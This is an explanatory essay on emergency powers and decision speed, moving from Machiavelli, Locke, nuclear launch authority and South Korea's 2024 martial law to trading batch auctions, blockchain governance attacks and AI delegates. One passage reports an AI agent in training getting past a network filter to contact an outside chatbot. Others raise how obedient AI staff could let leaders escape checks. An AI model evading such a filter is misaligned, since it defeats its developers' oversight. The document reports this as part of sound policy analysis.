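In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a *dictator*, a magistrate who served for at most six months and could give orders without consulting anyone. Niccolò Machiavelli's *Discourses on Livy* (1531) counts this office among the main causes of Rome's greatness (in the chapter *That the authority of the dictator did good and not harm*). He argues that ordinary institutions are slow because no council or magistrate can do everything alone, and settling differences takes time. A republic without an emergency office must therefore either follow its procedures and be ruined or break them. Breaking them might save it once, but ambitious people would later use the precedent for worse ends.

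Machiavelli claims that no dictator ever harmed Rome while the city followed its normal rules for appointing one. The office had a fixed term, and its holder could not take away the rights of the senate or the people. But a lawful appointment offers little protection if the people making it can't refuse. In 82 BC, the general Sulla occupied Rome with his army, and an assembly then passed a law making him dictator with no time limit.

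John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that lawmakers don't meet all the time, can't foresee everything and are "too numerous, and so too slow" to handle urgent business. He concluded that rulers need *prerogative*, the power to act for the public good without a law's permission and sometimes against the law. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. He also thought good rulers could be the most dangerous to liberty, because bad successors would claim the same powers. If a ruler and the people disagreed about whether he had abused his prerogative, Locke saw "no judge on earth" who could decide, so the people's last resort was to resist.

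Alexander Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 70*, defended the plan to give the United States a single president. He expected one person to show more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" (speed) than any group. He also argued that a single leader is easier to hold responsible, because members of a council can blame one another. In a legislature, however, he thought quick decisions were "oftener an evil than a benefit", since disagreement makes lawmakers more careful and restrains the majority. He relied mostly on reasoning, and admitted that history offered little guidance on the question.

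### Temporary discretion or a standing rule?

Suppose the investment firm can complete its purchase of the wells in 3 days, but the town needs 6 days to respond even with its shortened procedure. The council could authorize the water manager in advance to spend up to $5 million over the next 90 days to protect the water supply. Or it could pass a standing rule requiring the town clerk to beat any offer for the wells below $5 million. In both cases, the council would have deliberated before the sale began, so the town would need only one day to bid.

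If a chemical spill ruins the wells, the manager can decide not to buy them, but the clerk has to bid anyway. However, the manager might panic and overpay, or buy land from a friend. The clerk has no such choice, but a seller who knows the rule could ask an accomplice to offer $4.9 million to drive up the price the town pays. The council could keep its limit secret, though that would make the limit harder for residents to check.

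| | Temporary discretion | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on how fast one person or a small group can judge the situation | Depends on how fast someone can check the condition |
| Likely error | A hurried misjudgment | Action in a case the rule's authors didn't foresee |
| Likely abuse | Using the power for something else, or keeping it after the danger has passed | Triggering the rule on purpose, or denying that its condition holds |
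| Best use | Threats that nobody could describe in advance | Threats that people can recognize when they see them |

Temporary powers can last much longer than planned, even when a parliament supervises them. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency, which it could do for up to 12 days without parliament's approval. Parliament then extended it six times. The state of emergency lasted almost two years, and shortly before it ended, a law made some of its powers permanent.

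### Sixty days to end a war

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 after the Vietnam War, requires a president who sends American forces into hostilities to notify Congress within 48 hours. The president then has 60 days to end the action unless Congress authorizes it, so in principle Congress can end a war by not acting. The president can take another 30 days if the troops need them to withdraw safely (Bangor Daily News, 2026).

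The rule got a serious test in 2026, when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. A ceasefire started on 7 April, and the deadline fell on 1 May. On 30 April, the Senate blocked a resolution against the war by 50 votes to 47, according to Common Dreams. OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026) reports that this was the sixth such attempt to fail and that Congress then left town for a week. On 1 May, President Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire, so in his administration's view he had met the deadline. Legal analysts writing for Just Security (2026) rejected the claim that a ceasefire had stopped the countdown to the deadline.

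Much of this dispute is about the word "hostilities". In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya was too limited to count as hostilities, and it continued the bombing past the 60th day. Federal courts have long avoided such disputes (Defense One, 2026). A standing rule is much weaker if the person it restrains can decide whether it applies.

The deadline was also too late to affect the bombing of Iran. The fighting lasted 38 days, so a president could have obeyed the Resolution in full and still fought the whole campaign without a vote. Congress can act sooner, but the president can veto its decision. The original law let Congress end a war by a vote the president could not veto, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such votes unenforceable. Congress passed resolutions against President Trump's military policies in 2019 and 2020, but PolitiFact notes that neither had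 enough support to override his veto.

Senators voted six times in two months on whether to end the war in Iran, and each time too few of them voted to do so. The failure to stop the war therefore doesn't show that Congress was too slow.

### Six minutes to decide on nuclear war

American presidents can order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress, the defense secretary or anyone else. The president can choose from options that the military has already prepared. Officers should refuse an order that is clearly illegal, but they would have very little time to judge it.

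The usual justification for letting the US president alone order a nuclear launch is speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less. Officers would need part of that time to confirm the attack, and missile crews would need several minutes to carry out an order. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

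A quick decision is especially dangerous when real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Consider a hypothetical warning system that never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, while a real attack comes on one day in a million. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the president waits a few minutes for a second, independent system with the same error rate to confirm the warning, false alarms confirmed by both systems are as rare as attacks, and a confirmed alarm has a 50 percent chance of being real.

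Warning systems used to check each other must not share a source of error. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise appeared on live screens at several American command centers. The centers all showed the same attack because they received the same faulty data. Officers needed six or seven minutes to confirm from separate radars and satellites that nothing was coming.

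Speed is a much weaker reason for letting one person start a nuclear war, because a president who wants to strike first usually chooses the timing and can wait a few hours for others to agree. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defense secretary to confirm that a first-strike order is genuine and the attorney general to confirm that it is legal. Some members of Congress want to go further and require a declaration of war. Opponents of such limits worry that enemies would be less afraid of a president who needs permission.

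After a warning, the president may have more time to decide than the missiles' flight suggests, because American submarines could survive an attack and retaliate later. The Soviet Union dealt with the same problem through a system called Perimeter, which David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Officers in a protected bunker could launch missiles if their leaders had activated the system, the officers had lost contact with them, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. A leader who trusted the system had less reason to act on a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow even if he waited and died. But a mistake in checking the conditions could start a nuclear war.

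### How did South Korea's parliament act in one night?

The South Korean National Assembly's vote against martial law in December 2024 is the clearest recent case of an assembly beating an executive that moved first. Most of the times below come from Won (2024), *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea*. The helicopter times come from Kang and Kim (2026), *On the day martial law was declared*, which draws on the pilots' radio messages. Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* gives the time of the call for a session. Accounts of when the president spoke differ by a few minutes.

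| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:28 p.m. | President Yoon Suk Yeol declares martial law on television |
| 10:40 p.m. | The main opposition party calls for an emergency session |
| 10:59 to 11:11 p.m. | Helicopters carrying troops wait for permission to enter Seoul's airspace |
| Soon after 11:25 p.m. | The new martial law commander bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| Around midnight | More than 200 soldiers reach the Assembly's grounds by helicopter |
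| 12:45 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 1:01 a.m. | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| 1:14 a.m. | A helicopter brings more troops but leaves within minutes |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet formally ends martial law |

The Assembly voted 2 hours and 33 minutes after the declaration, and the cabinet took another 3 hours and 29 minutes to carry out the decision, for a total of about six hours.

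Under the South Korean constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members, or 151 of 300, demand it. Because of this rule, lawmakers did not have to work out that night who could end martial law or whether the president could refuse. They also didn't need to draft a policy or negotiate amendments, because they were voting only on whether martial law should end. Eighteen members of President Yoon's own party voted yes, according to To Vima's *The Six Hours of Chaos That Dragged South Korea Into Martial Law* (2024).

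The condition was also much harder to dispute than the one in the War Powers Resolution. Yoon could claim that the country faced an emergency, but he couldn't plausibly deny that 190 votes exceeded the required 151. While lawmakers shouted that soldiers were coming, the Assembly's speaker insisted on following the correct procedure so that Yoon could not reject the vote on a technicality.

Lawmakers also noticed the threat immediately because Yoon announced it on television, whereas a company that buys up land through subsidiaries makes no such announcement. Enough members could reach the chamber, though some had to climb over walls to get past the police.

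South Korea took much longer over questions that needed evidence. The Assembly impeached President Yoon on 14 December 2024, after a first attempt failed, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025, 122 days after he declared martial law. A court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026, and an appeals court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). South Koreans could safely take this long because the Assembly had already stopped the immediate danger.

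### How much of it was luck?

Soldiers were inside the building for 16 minutes before the vote. Their helicopters had waited 12 minutes for permission to enter Seoul, and the next group landed 13 minutes too late. If the police and soldiers had kept out 40 of the members who voted, the motion would have failed.

The soldiers could also have tried harder to stop the vote. Kwak, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon told him to "break down the doors" and drag the lawmakers out before enough of them had arrived. The Korea Times (2024) reports that Kwak halted his troops after officers at the scene told him they couldn't go on. According to the translation published as The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Constitutional Court later said the Assembly owed its quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive" way that soldiers and police did their duties.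 If the building had been surrounded by the loyal robots that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about, the lawmakers might not have been able to use the rule they had.

A check inside the executive had already failed that evening. The constitution requires the cabinet to discuss martial law before the president declares it, but the meeting reportedly lasted five minutes. Several participants testified that Yoon simply told them his decision, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*.

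South Korean lawmakers have since tried to depend less on luck. In 2025, they banned anyone from obstructing members on their way into the Assembly and barred soldiers and police from entering without the speaker's approval, according to BBC's *South Korea revises martial law rules after political crisis* (2025). Six parties later proposed a constitutional amendment that would end martial law unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours. The opposition blocked it in 2026, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*.

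Under the present rule, martial law continues if lawmakers can't vote, so a president who wants to keep it has a reason to surround the building and keep them out. The amendment would have removed that reason by ending martial law if they couldn't vote. But a real invasion might scatter the lawmakers, and martial law would then lapse when the army needed it most.

### Does keeping up concentrate power?

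In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that the separation of powers assumes legislatures deliberate slowly and write general rules for the future, while executives deal with the present. As economic and social life speeds up, laws go out of date sooner and more situations seem urgent. Legislatures then hand more decisions to executives, including economic decisions unrelated to war. Scheuerman sees this as a danger to democracy and wants institutions to adapt to prevent it.

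The American response to the 2008 financial crisis fits his account. The Treasury asked Congress on 20 September for authority to spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets. The House rejected the first bill on 29 September, but Congress passed a revised one on 3 October. This was very fast for a major law, partly because the law left so many decisions to the Treasury, which soon chose to invest in banks instead of buying the mortgage assets.

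In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democratic government and that countries should get rid of them. In her account, wars used to require legislators to authorize them and large numbers of soldiers to agree to fight. With nuclear weapons, a leader can kill millions of people with the help of very few, and there is too little time to ask anyone else.

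In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Scarry argues that an emergency need not rule out thought, because people can do much of their thinking beforehand. Her examples are people who learn to revive someone whose heart has stopped and communities that agree in advance to help one another in a disaster. This preparation lets them act within seconds or hours. South Korea's constitutional rule worked in much the same way.

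Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are much less worried about strong executives. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they agree that legislatures and courts are too slow to control a modern president in a crisis, but argue that politics still constrains him. Presidents need public support to win elections and get things done. A president whom people distrust may therefore choose to limit himself, for example by appointing members of the other party or releasing information that lets outsiders check his claims. Posner and Vermeule also think fear of dictatorship is exaggerated, since rich democracies with powerful executives have rarely become dictatorships.

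The events in Seoul support part of this argument. Crowds, soldiers and members of Yoon's own party did more to restrain him than his legal duty to consult the cabinet. But the law helped them too, because everyone learned from the Assembly's vote at the same moment that Yoon had to give up his emergency powers. The soldiers began to leave soon afterwards. Without the vote, each officer would have had to guess what the others would do, as in Singh's account of coups.

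Political constraints take time to work, and voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. Posner and Vermeule's evidence also comes from governments staffed by people, so it gives little reason to think these constraints would restrain a leader with an obedient AI staff.

The town could lose control of its water in the same gradual way. Suppose the firm's first purchase takes 3 days, so the council lets the mayor make bids without a vote. A year later the firm needs only an hour, and the mayor lets an AI system bid for him. The council renews both arrangements every 90 days because the firm is still there. Each decision makes sense on its own, but residents now depend on one official who approves purchases after a machine has made them, even if the firm never bought the wells.

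## Can rules slow the faster side down?

The council could stay in charge of bidding if buying the wells took longer. Suppose a state law delays every sale of waterworks until 10 days after the buyer announces it. The firm's agents can still have a contract ready in 3 days, but the lock-in time is now 10 days and the town needs only 6 to respond. The council can vote on each bid, and the mayor has no reason to let an AI system bid for him.

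A rule like this postpones when a move becomes final, but it doesn't slow the firm's thinking or work. The best measurements of such rules come from financial markets, where computers record when each order arrives.

### Races that last microseconds

When a price changes in one market, some offers in related markets are briefly out of date. The first trader to react can buy at the old price and sell at the new one. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines price gaps between a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. Competition made traders faster, and the median gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit from a gap hardly changed, because one trader still reacted first and could collect it. One company spent about $300 million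 on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut a signal's round trip by 3 milliseconds, but microwave links were soon faster.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured such races across a whole exchange, using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages include failed orders, which ordinary market data leave out, so they show who lost each race as well as who won. Traders raced 537 times a day over the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies. The winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds (millionths of a second) on average, and most often by 5 to 10. These margins are so small that in about 4 percent of races the exchange's computers let the later message win.

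Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for the average FTSE 100 share but accounted for about 22 percent of the value traded. Six firms won 82 percent of them. The average race earned the winner only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the total comes to about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. That figure is extrapolated from limited data, so it is less certain than the London measurements. Other investors bear much of the cost of the races, because traders who expect to lose them protect themselves by offering worse prices. Ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by an estimated 17 percent.

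### How batch auctions work

An ordinary exchange handles orders one at a time, so a lead of a few microseconds can decide who gets a trade. Budish and colleagues propose holding an auction at fixed intervals instead, for example every tenth of a second:

1. During the interval, traders can send, change or withdraw orders, but they can't see one another's.
2. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares people want to buy and sell at each price.
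3. It finds the price at which the two totals match. Buyers who offered more and sellers who asked for less all trade at that price.
4. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, the exchange fills those from earlier intervals first and divides what remains in proportion. Arriving early within an interval brings no advantage.

Suppose good news raises a share's value from $10.00 to $10.10 while a slow trader is still offering 100 shares at $10.00. Firm A reacts in 1 millisecond and Firm B in 2. On an ordinary exchange, A buys the shares and gains $10, and B gets nothing. If the exchange instead holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, A can bid without competition from B only if the news arrives between 1 and 2 milliseconds before an auction closes, which happens 1 percent of the time. Otherwise both bids usually reach the same auction, and the firms push the price up to almost $10.10,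 so the slow trader loses very little. If she can react in 20 milliseconds, she also has an 80 percent chance of withdrawing her offer before the auction closes.

More generally, if one trader is faster by d and the interval lasts T, the lead matters in only about d/T of cases.

The interval has to be long enough for the people who need protection. A tenth of a second is enough for a slightly slower computer but not for a council that needs 6 days. The seller of the wells could run a similar auction over a month, collecting sealed bids and opening them all on day 30. The firm would then gain nothing from having its bid ready on the first morning, and the town would win if it offered more. The firm's agents could still use the month to estimate the wells' value more accurately than the town does.

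### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

A short pause can also help when automated trading gets out of control. During the collapse in American share prices on 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Many traders had left automatic instructions to sell if the price fell to a certain level, and each sale could trigger more. FIA's *Special Report* explains that the pause gave other traders time to submit new orders, which the exchange could match with the waiting sell orders.

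The US market regulators' final report, the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (September 2010), found that selling pressure eased after the pause, more buyers appeared and the E-Mini began to recover. Prices turned around before the large sell order that had set off the fall was finished, since that order ran until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

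This is good evidence that a very short pause can break a chain of automated reactions, though nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. It covered only one market. At about the same time, buyers disappeared from the markets for many individual shares, some of which traded for a cent. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. Five seconds is enough time for trading programs to send new orders, but not for people to find out why prices are falling.

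### A vote that took effect at once

Some blockchain projects let members vote through software that carries out the result automatically. Beanstalk, which issued a digital coin meant to be worth one dollar, had a procedure for emergency repairs. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), a two-thirds majority could put a proposal into effect immediately if it had been submitted at least 24 hours earlier.

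On 16 April 2022, an unknown person submitted two proposals that appeared to donate money to Ukraine. According to Beanstalk's published record of a public meeting after the attack, the founders said the proposals had seemed strange. They were the first that the development team hadn't known about beforehand. But the founders trusted their voting system and took no action.

The next day, the attacker took out a *flash loan*, which a borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. The attacker used the loan, worth about $1 billion, to buy more than two thirds of the votes, passed a proposal to take Beanstalk's funds, and then repaid the loan. All this happened in a single transaction, so the other members had no chance to vote against the proposal. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million. The team quickly shut down the voting system,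 but the money was already gone. Morris's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022) reports that the team offered the attacker a reward for returning 90 percent of the money.

Beanstalk's 24-hour wait came before the attacker had many votes, so members had little reason to think the proposal would pass. If there had been a wait between the vote and its effect, members would have seen the hostile majority while they could still act. Such a wait is called a *veto window*, a fixed period in which people can stop a decision before it takes effect. Blockchain projects usually enforce one with a program called a timelock, which holds an approved decision until the period ends.

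Maker, another blockchain project, switched on a 24-hour delay in February 2020, two weeks after researchers first warned it about a possible takeover, according to *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020). A delay between getting votes and using them would also prevent a takeover using a flash loan, because the borrower has to repay the loan before the vote begins. An attacker would have to buy the votes or borrow them for longer, which costs more and gives others time to notice.

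### What does a delay cost in an emergency?

Compound, a blockchain lending service, had a long delay before changes took effect but no emergency procedure. On 29 September 2021, a software update that its members had approved took effect and began giving some users too many of the service's tokens. Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that created Compound, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change required a seven-day process (The Block, *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*).

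A member submitted a temporary fix within hours. He withdrew it a week later, after the vote, because it would have broken other services that relied on Compound. The permanent repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update, according to Compound (2021). By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 tokens but still held about 200,000 that they shouldn't have received. The unreturned tokens were worth roughly $64 million at the price in BloombergQuint's *DeFi Platform Mistakenly Sends $89 Million; CEO Begs Return*.

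Beanstalk's emergency procedure let an attacker act immediately, while Compound had no such procedure, so its members couldn't stop a mistake. A group could avoid both problems by letting a few trusted people pause payments at once while making every new payment wait. The power to pause could have stopped Compound's losses within hours, and nobody could have used it to take Beanstalk's money. In the town, a health officer could close a contaminated well immediately but could not sell it.

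The people who hold this power could still abuse it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on blockchain groups, warns that people who can cancel any proposal will let only the decisions they like pass. A pause that ends after a week unless members renew it would limit the damage.

### Rules for AI organizations

Governments already impose similar delays on companies run by people. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days. A bidder who makes a public offer for a company's shares must keep it open for at least 20 business days. If shareholders offer more shares than the bidder wants, it must generally buy the same proportion from each of them. Shareholders therefore don't have to rush to sell before studying the offer, much as traders in a batch auction gain nothing by arriving first.

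Lawmakers could apply the same methods to centrally directed AI organizations:

| Rule | How it helps a slower group | How an organization might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice before a sale | The group notices sooner and has longer to respond | Buying the company that owns the asset instead |
| Delayed effect for large transactions | The move takes longer to lock in | Splitting one purchase into many small ones |
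| Limits on automated filings or votes | The group faces fewer matters at once | Filing under many names |
| Outside evaluators inside the organization | The group learns of a dangerous plan sooner | Keeping the plan on systems the evaluators can't see |

A limit on filings would help the council that can consider only one matter at a time. In 2025, after AI tools had made it easy to write grant applications in bulk, the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six a year. The limit works because the agency knows who is applying. Many blockchain projects allow each account only one active proposal, but an attacker can get around this by opening more accounts.

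The right length for a delay depends on how quickly the slower group can respond. The town needs 22 days to respond under its original procedure, or 19 if the buyer has to notify the town clerk directly. It needs only 6 under its shortened procedure. A population that speeds up its decisions can therefore protect itself with a shorter delay, which is less of a burden on everyone else.

The cost of a mandatory wait depends on how many harmless transactions it delays. Suppose a state has 5,000 business sales a year and a 10-day wait costs the parties $1,000 per sale. Delaying every sale would cost $5 million a year. Delaying only the 50 that involve waterworks, power lines and similar assets would cost $50,000, which would be worth paying to prevent even one bad sale of a town's wells. Price changes can usually be reversed, so they don't need a delay.

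### Slowing AI development itself

In 2026, some AI developers also proposed slowing AI development. In September, two months after the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

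OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently paused some of their work. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

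OpenAI paused more work after 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation involving tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

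US President Donald Trump declined to require any slowdown. He said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). A few days later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

The companies' pauses lasted weeks, which may be long enough to repair a monitoring system but is far too short to pass most legislation. The EU's AI Act took more than three years, and *Full-Stack Alignment* describes democratic feedback and regulation as taking years or decades. Slower development would give lawmakers more time before the next generation of models arrives, but it would do little to slow an investment firm whose current agents can already buy the wells in 3 days.

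Voluntary pauses also depend on what competitors do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The August and September pauses show that companies will sometimes stop anyway, at least briefly and after their own systems have caused trouble.

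### Who can enforce a delay?

Delays are easiest to enforce when every transaction has to pass through one place. A land registry can refuse to record the sale of the wells before day 10, however fast the buyer's agents are. The buyer can't become the legal owner until the sale is recorded, so the registry doesn't have to catch anyone breaking the rule.

Without such a gatekeeper, someone has to detect a forbidden move and stop it in time. *Blockchain Large Language Models* (2023) presents a monitoring tool that ranked the Beanstalk attack as the most abnormal transaction in the project's history. A well-connected monitor could have seen the transaction about 30 seconds before it took effect. People could hardly have discussed it in that time, but software could have paused the project if members had authorized this in advance. The 30-second estimate comes from the tool's developers, who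 tested the tool on a past attack. Members would also have to accept false alarms that sometimes halt honest business.

A veto window protects people only if they can see what will take effect at the end of it. In May 2023, members of the blockchain project Tornado Cash approved a proposal that looked almost the same as an earlier, harmless one. After the vote, the proposal's author replaced its code with a version that let him withdraw the project's tokens, according to *SoK*. A buyer could likewise change a contract after the town had inspected it, unless the registry checked that the two versions matched.

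Rules also apply only where the law can be enforced. The wells can't leave the state, so the delay applies to every buyer, wherever they come from. AI developers can train models abroad, and a pause in one country doesn't stop companies in others. Exchanges face a milder version of this problem, since traders who profit from speed can trade elsewhere, and exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections and data. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

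Even an enforceable delay may go unused if nobody is paying attention. Over two months in 2023, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals to Synthetify, a nearly inactive blockchain project. Each vote stayed open for seven days, and nobody else voted. The attacker then submitted a proposal with hidden code for withdrawing the project's money, and it passed without opposition. Other blockchain groups also had low turnout. Across the 26 that *SoK* analyzed, holders used an average of only 5 percent of all voting tokens.

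## How could AI delegates speed up a population?

Few members of blockchain groups vote, even when they have a week. An AI delegate could vote in a member's name within seconds of seeing a proposal. A population that used delegates might decide much faster, because it wouldn't have to wait for people to read and vote.

Consider the nurse on night shifts, who would struggle to attend a hearing about the town's wells. She could use a delegate in five steps:

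1. The delegate interviews her about the wells, water charges and the town's debts, and keeps a record of her answers.
2. She gives it a mandate, which sets its aims and limits. For example, it may support any bid below $5 million but must ask her before it supports a higher water charge.
3. When the wells come up for sale, the delegate discusses the bid with other residents' delegates and votes.
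4. It reports what it did and why.
5. She corrects it if it got her wrong. She might change the vote, if the rules still allow that, or edit the record so that the delegate votes differently next time.

The nurse can complete the first two steps months before the sale, so only the third has to happen while the town is racing the investment firm. A standing rule also lets people do the thinking in advance, but a delegate can respond to an offer nobody foresaw by working out what the nurse would probably want.

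In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026), software engineers Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, who built a platform for AI delegates, agree with critics that knowing what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them.

### Four ways to divide the work

People can give a delegate a little of the work or nearly all of it. Suppose the town's 100 voters decide on a bid in three rounds: a draft, amendments and a final text. If people take two days to reply on average and each round ends once a majority has replied, the three rounds take 4.2 days in total without AI.

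| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people still do | Illustrative decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Summarizes each text and recommends an answer | Decide every item | 2.1 days |
| Draft and ratify | Negotiates a text with the other delegates | Approve or reject the final text | 1.4 days |
| Mandate with a veto window | Negotiates and votes within the mandate | Set the mandate beforehand, and object within 12 hours if they want to | 12 hours |
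| Standing proxy | Negotiates and votes, with immediate effect | Set the mandate beforehand, and correct the delegate afterwards | Minutes |

The estimated time with an adviser is based on the assumption that good summaries halve the average delay. Draft and ratify takes 1.4 days if people approve the first draft, and each rejection adds another 1.4 days.

If the firm can complete its purchase in 3 days, and the town notices immediately but needs a day to submit a bid, the voters have to decide in less than 2 days. With advisers, they would be about three hours late. The other three arrangements would be fast enough. But if the firm could finish in an hour, even standing proxies would be too slow, because submitting the bid would still take a day. The town would also have to automate its bidding.

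The length of a veto window determines how many people can use it. If the voters take as long to look at a notice as they do to answer a ballot, only about 22 of the 100 will see it within 12 hours, and about 63 will within two days. A 12-hour window therefore can't protect the town if it takes 51 objections to stop a bid, but it might if 10 are enough.

In every arrangement except the first, delegates do most of the arguing, so residents have less chance to change their minds than they would in slower deliberation.

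### What happened on Habermolt?

Low and Duys' platform, Habermolt, is a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and writes what it learns into a text file that it uses as memory. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it judges it knows enough to represent her. It writes an opinion in her name and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed as a shared position, and it can also propose one itself.

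The website then chooses a winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. If a majority of agents prefer one statement to each of the others, that statement wins. If the results go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares the strength of the victories.

Users can edit anything their agents have written, and the website recalculates the winner immediately. When an agent proposes a new statement, the website puts it in the middle of every other user's ranking until that user's agent next checks in, so nobody has to be online at the same time. Each user gets a weekly email about the recent action by her agent that an AI model judged most likely to misrepresent her.

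Habermolt is close to a standing proxy, although its statements don't bind anyone. It saves its users' attention but doesn't demonstrate fast decisions, since its statements took shape over weeks and its discussions have no automatic end. If the town used the same weekly emails for binding votes, a bid could be in force for days before the nurse read about it.

When Low and colleagues published their results in May 2026, the platform's 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations. To see whether the agents expressed their users' own views, the researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and equals 1 when these point in exactly the same direction.

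Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike (average similarity 0.745 among 766 opinions) than opinions that followed an interview about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consulting the user began with the same four words. A longer memory didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

The opinions may be similar because the AI model's default view fills the gaps in what an agent knows about its user. Agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747), so the problem probably isn't specific to one model. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views. Diversity is also only indirect evidence of accuracy, since users might really agree.

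The interview can distort a person's views too. Low and Duys give the example of a parent whose agent asks about banning social media for children under 15. She will lean toward a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

Users could have corrected such mistakes but rarely did. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. A correction usually updated the agent's memory but not the opinions it had already submitted to similar discussions, so the user of an active agent could have dozens of old opinions to find and fix one at a time.

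The low revision rate doesn't show that the other 83 users were satisfied, since they may never have looked. Low and Duys think people won't check an agent if the discussion changes nothing in their lives, so users might be more careful when their town's water is at stake. But real stakes may not be enough, since turnout is also low in blockchain groups that control large sums of money.

Low and colleagues also tested whether Habermolt's winning statements were useful. They compared its method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two AI models as judges. Each judge estimated how often a statement represented the agents better than a simple summary did, and rated how ready the statement was to put into practice, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

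| Method | Represented agents better than the summary (first judge / second judge) | Readiness for use, out of 5 (first judge / second judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's ranking | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One AI model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Habermolt's statements were the most representative but much less actionable than the more specific statements. Low and colleagues see this as a trade-off, because a statement that names who must act, and by when, gives people more to object to. But the judges disagreed about the size of the trade-off, and the second judge rated the specific statements almost as representative as Habermolt's. Asking the users themselves would be a better test.

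A vague statement would not help the town much against the investment firm. The delegates might agree within minutes that the town should protect its water, but someone would still have to decide whether to bid $4.8 million by Friday.

### How closely do delegates match the people they represent?

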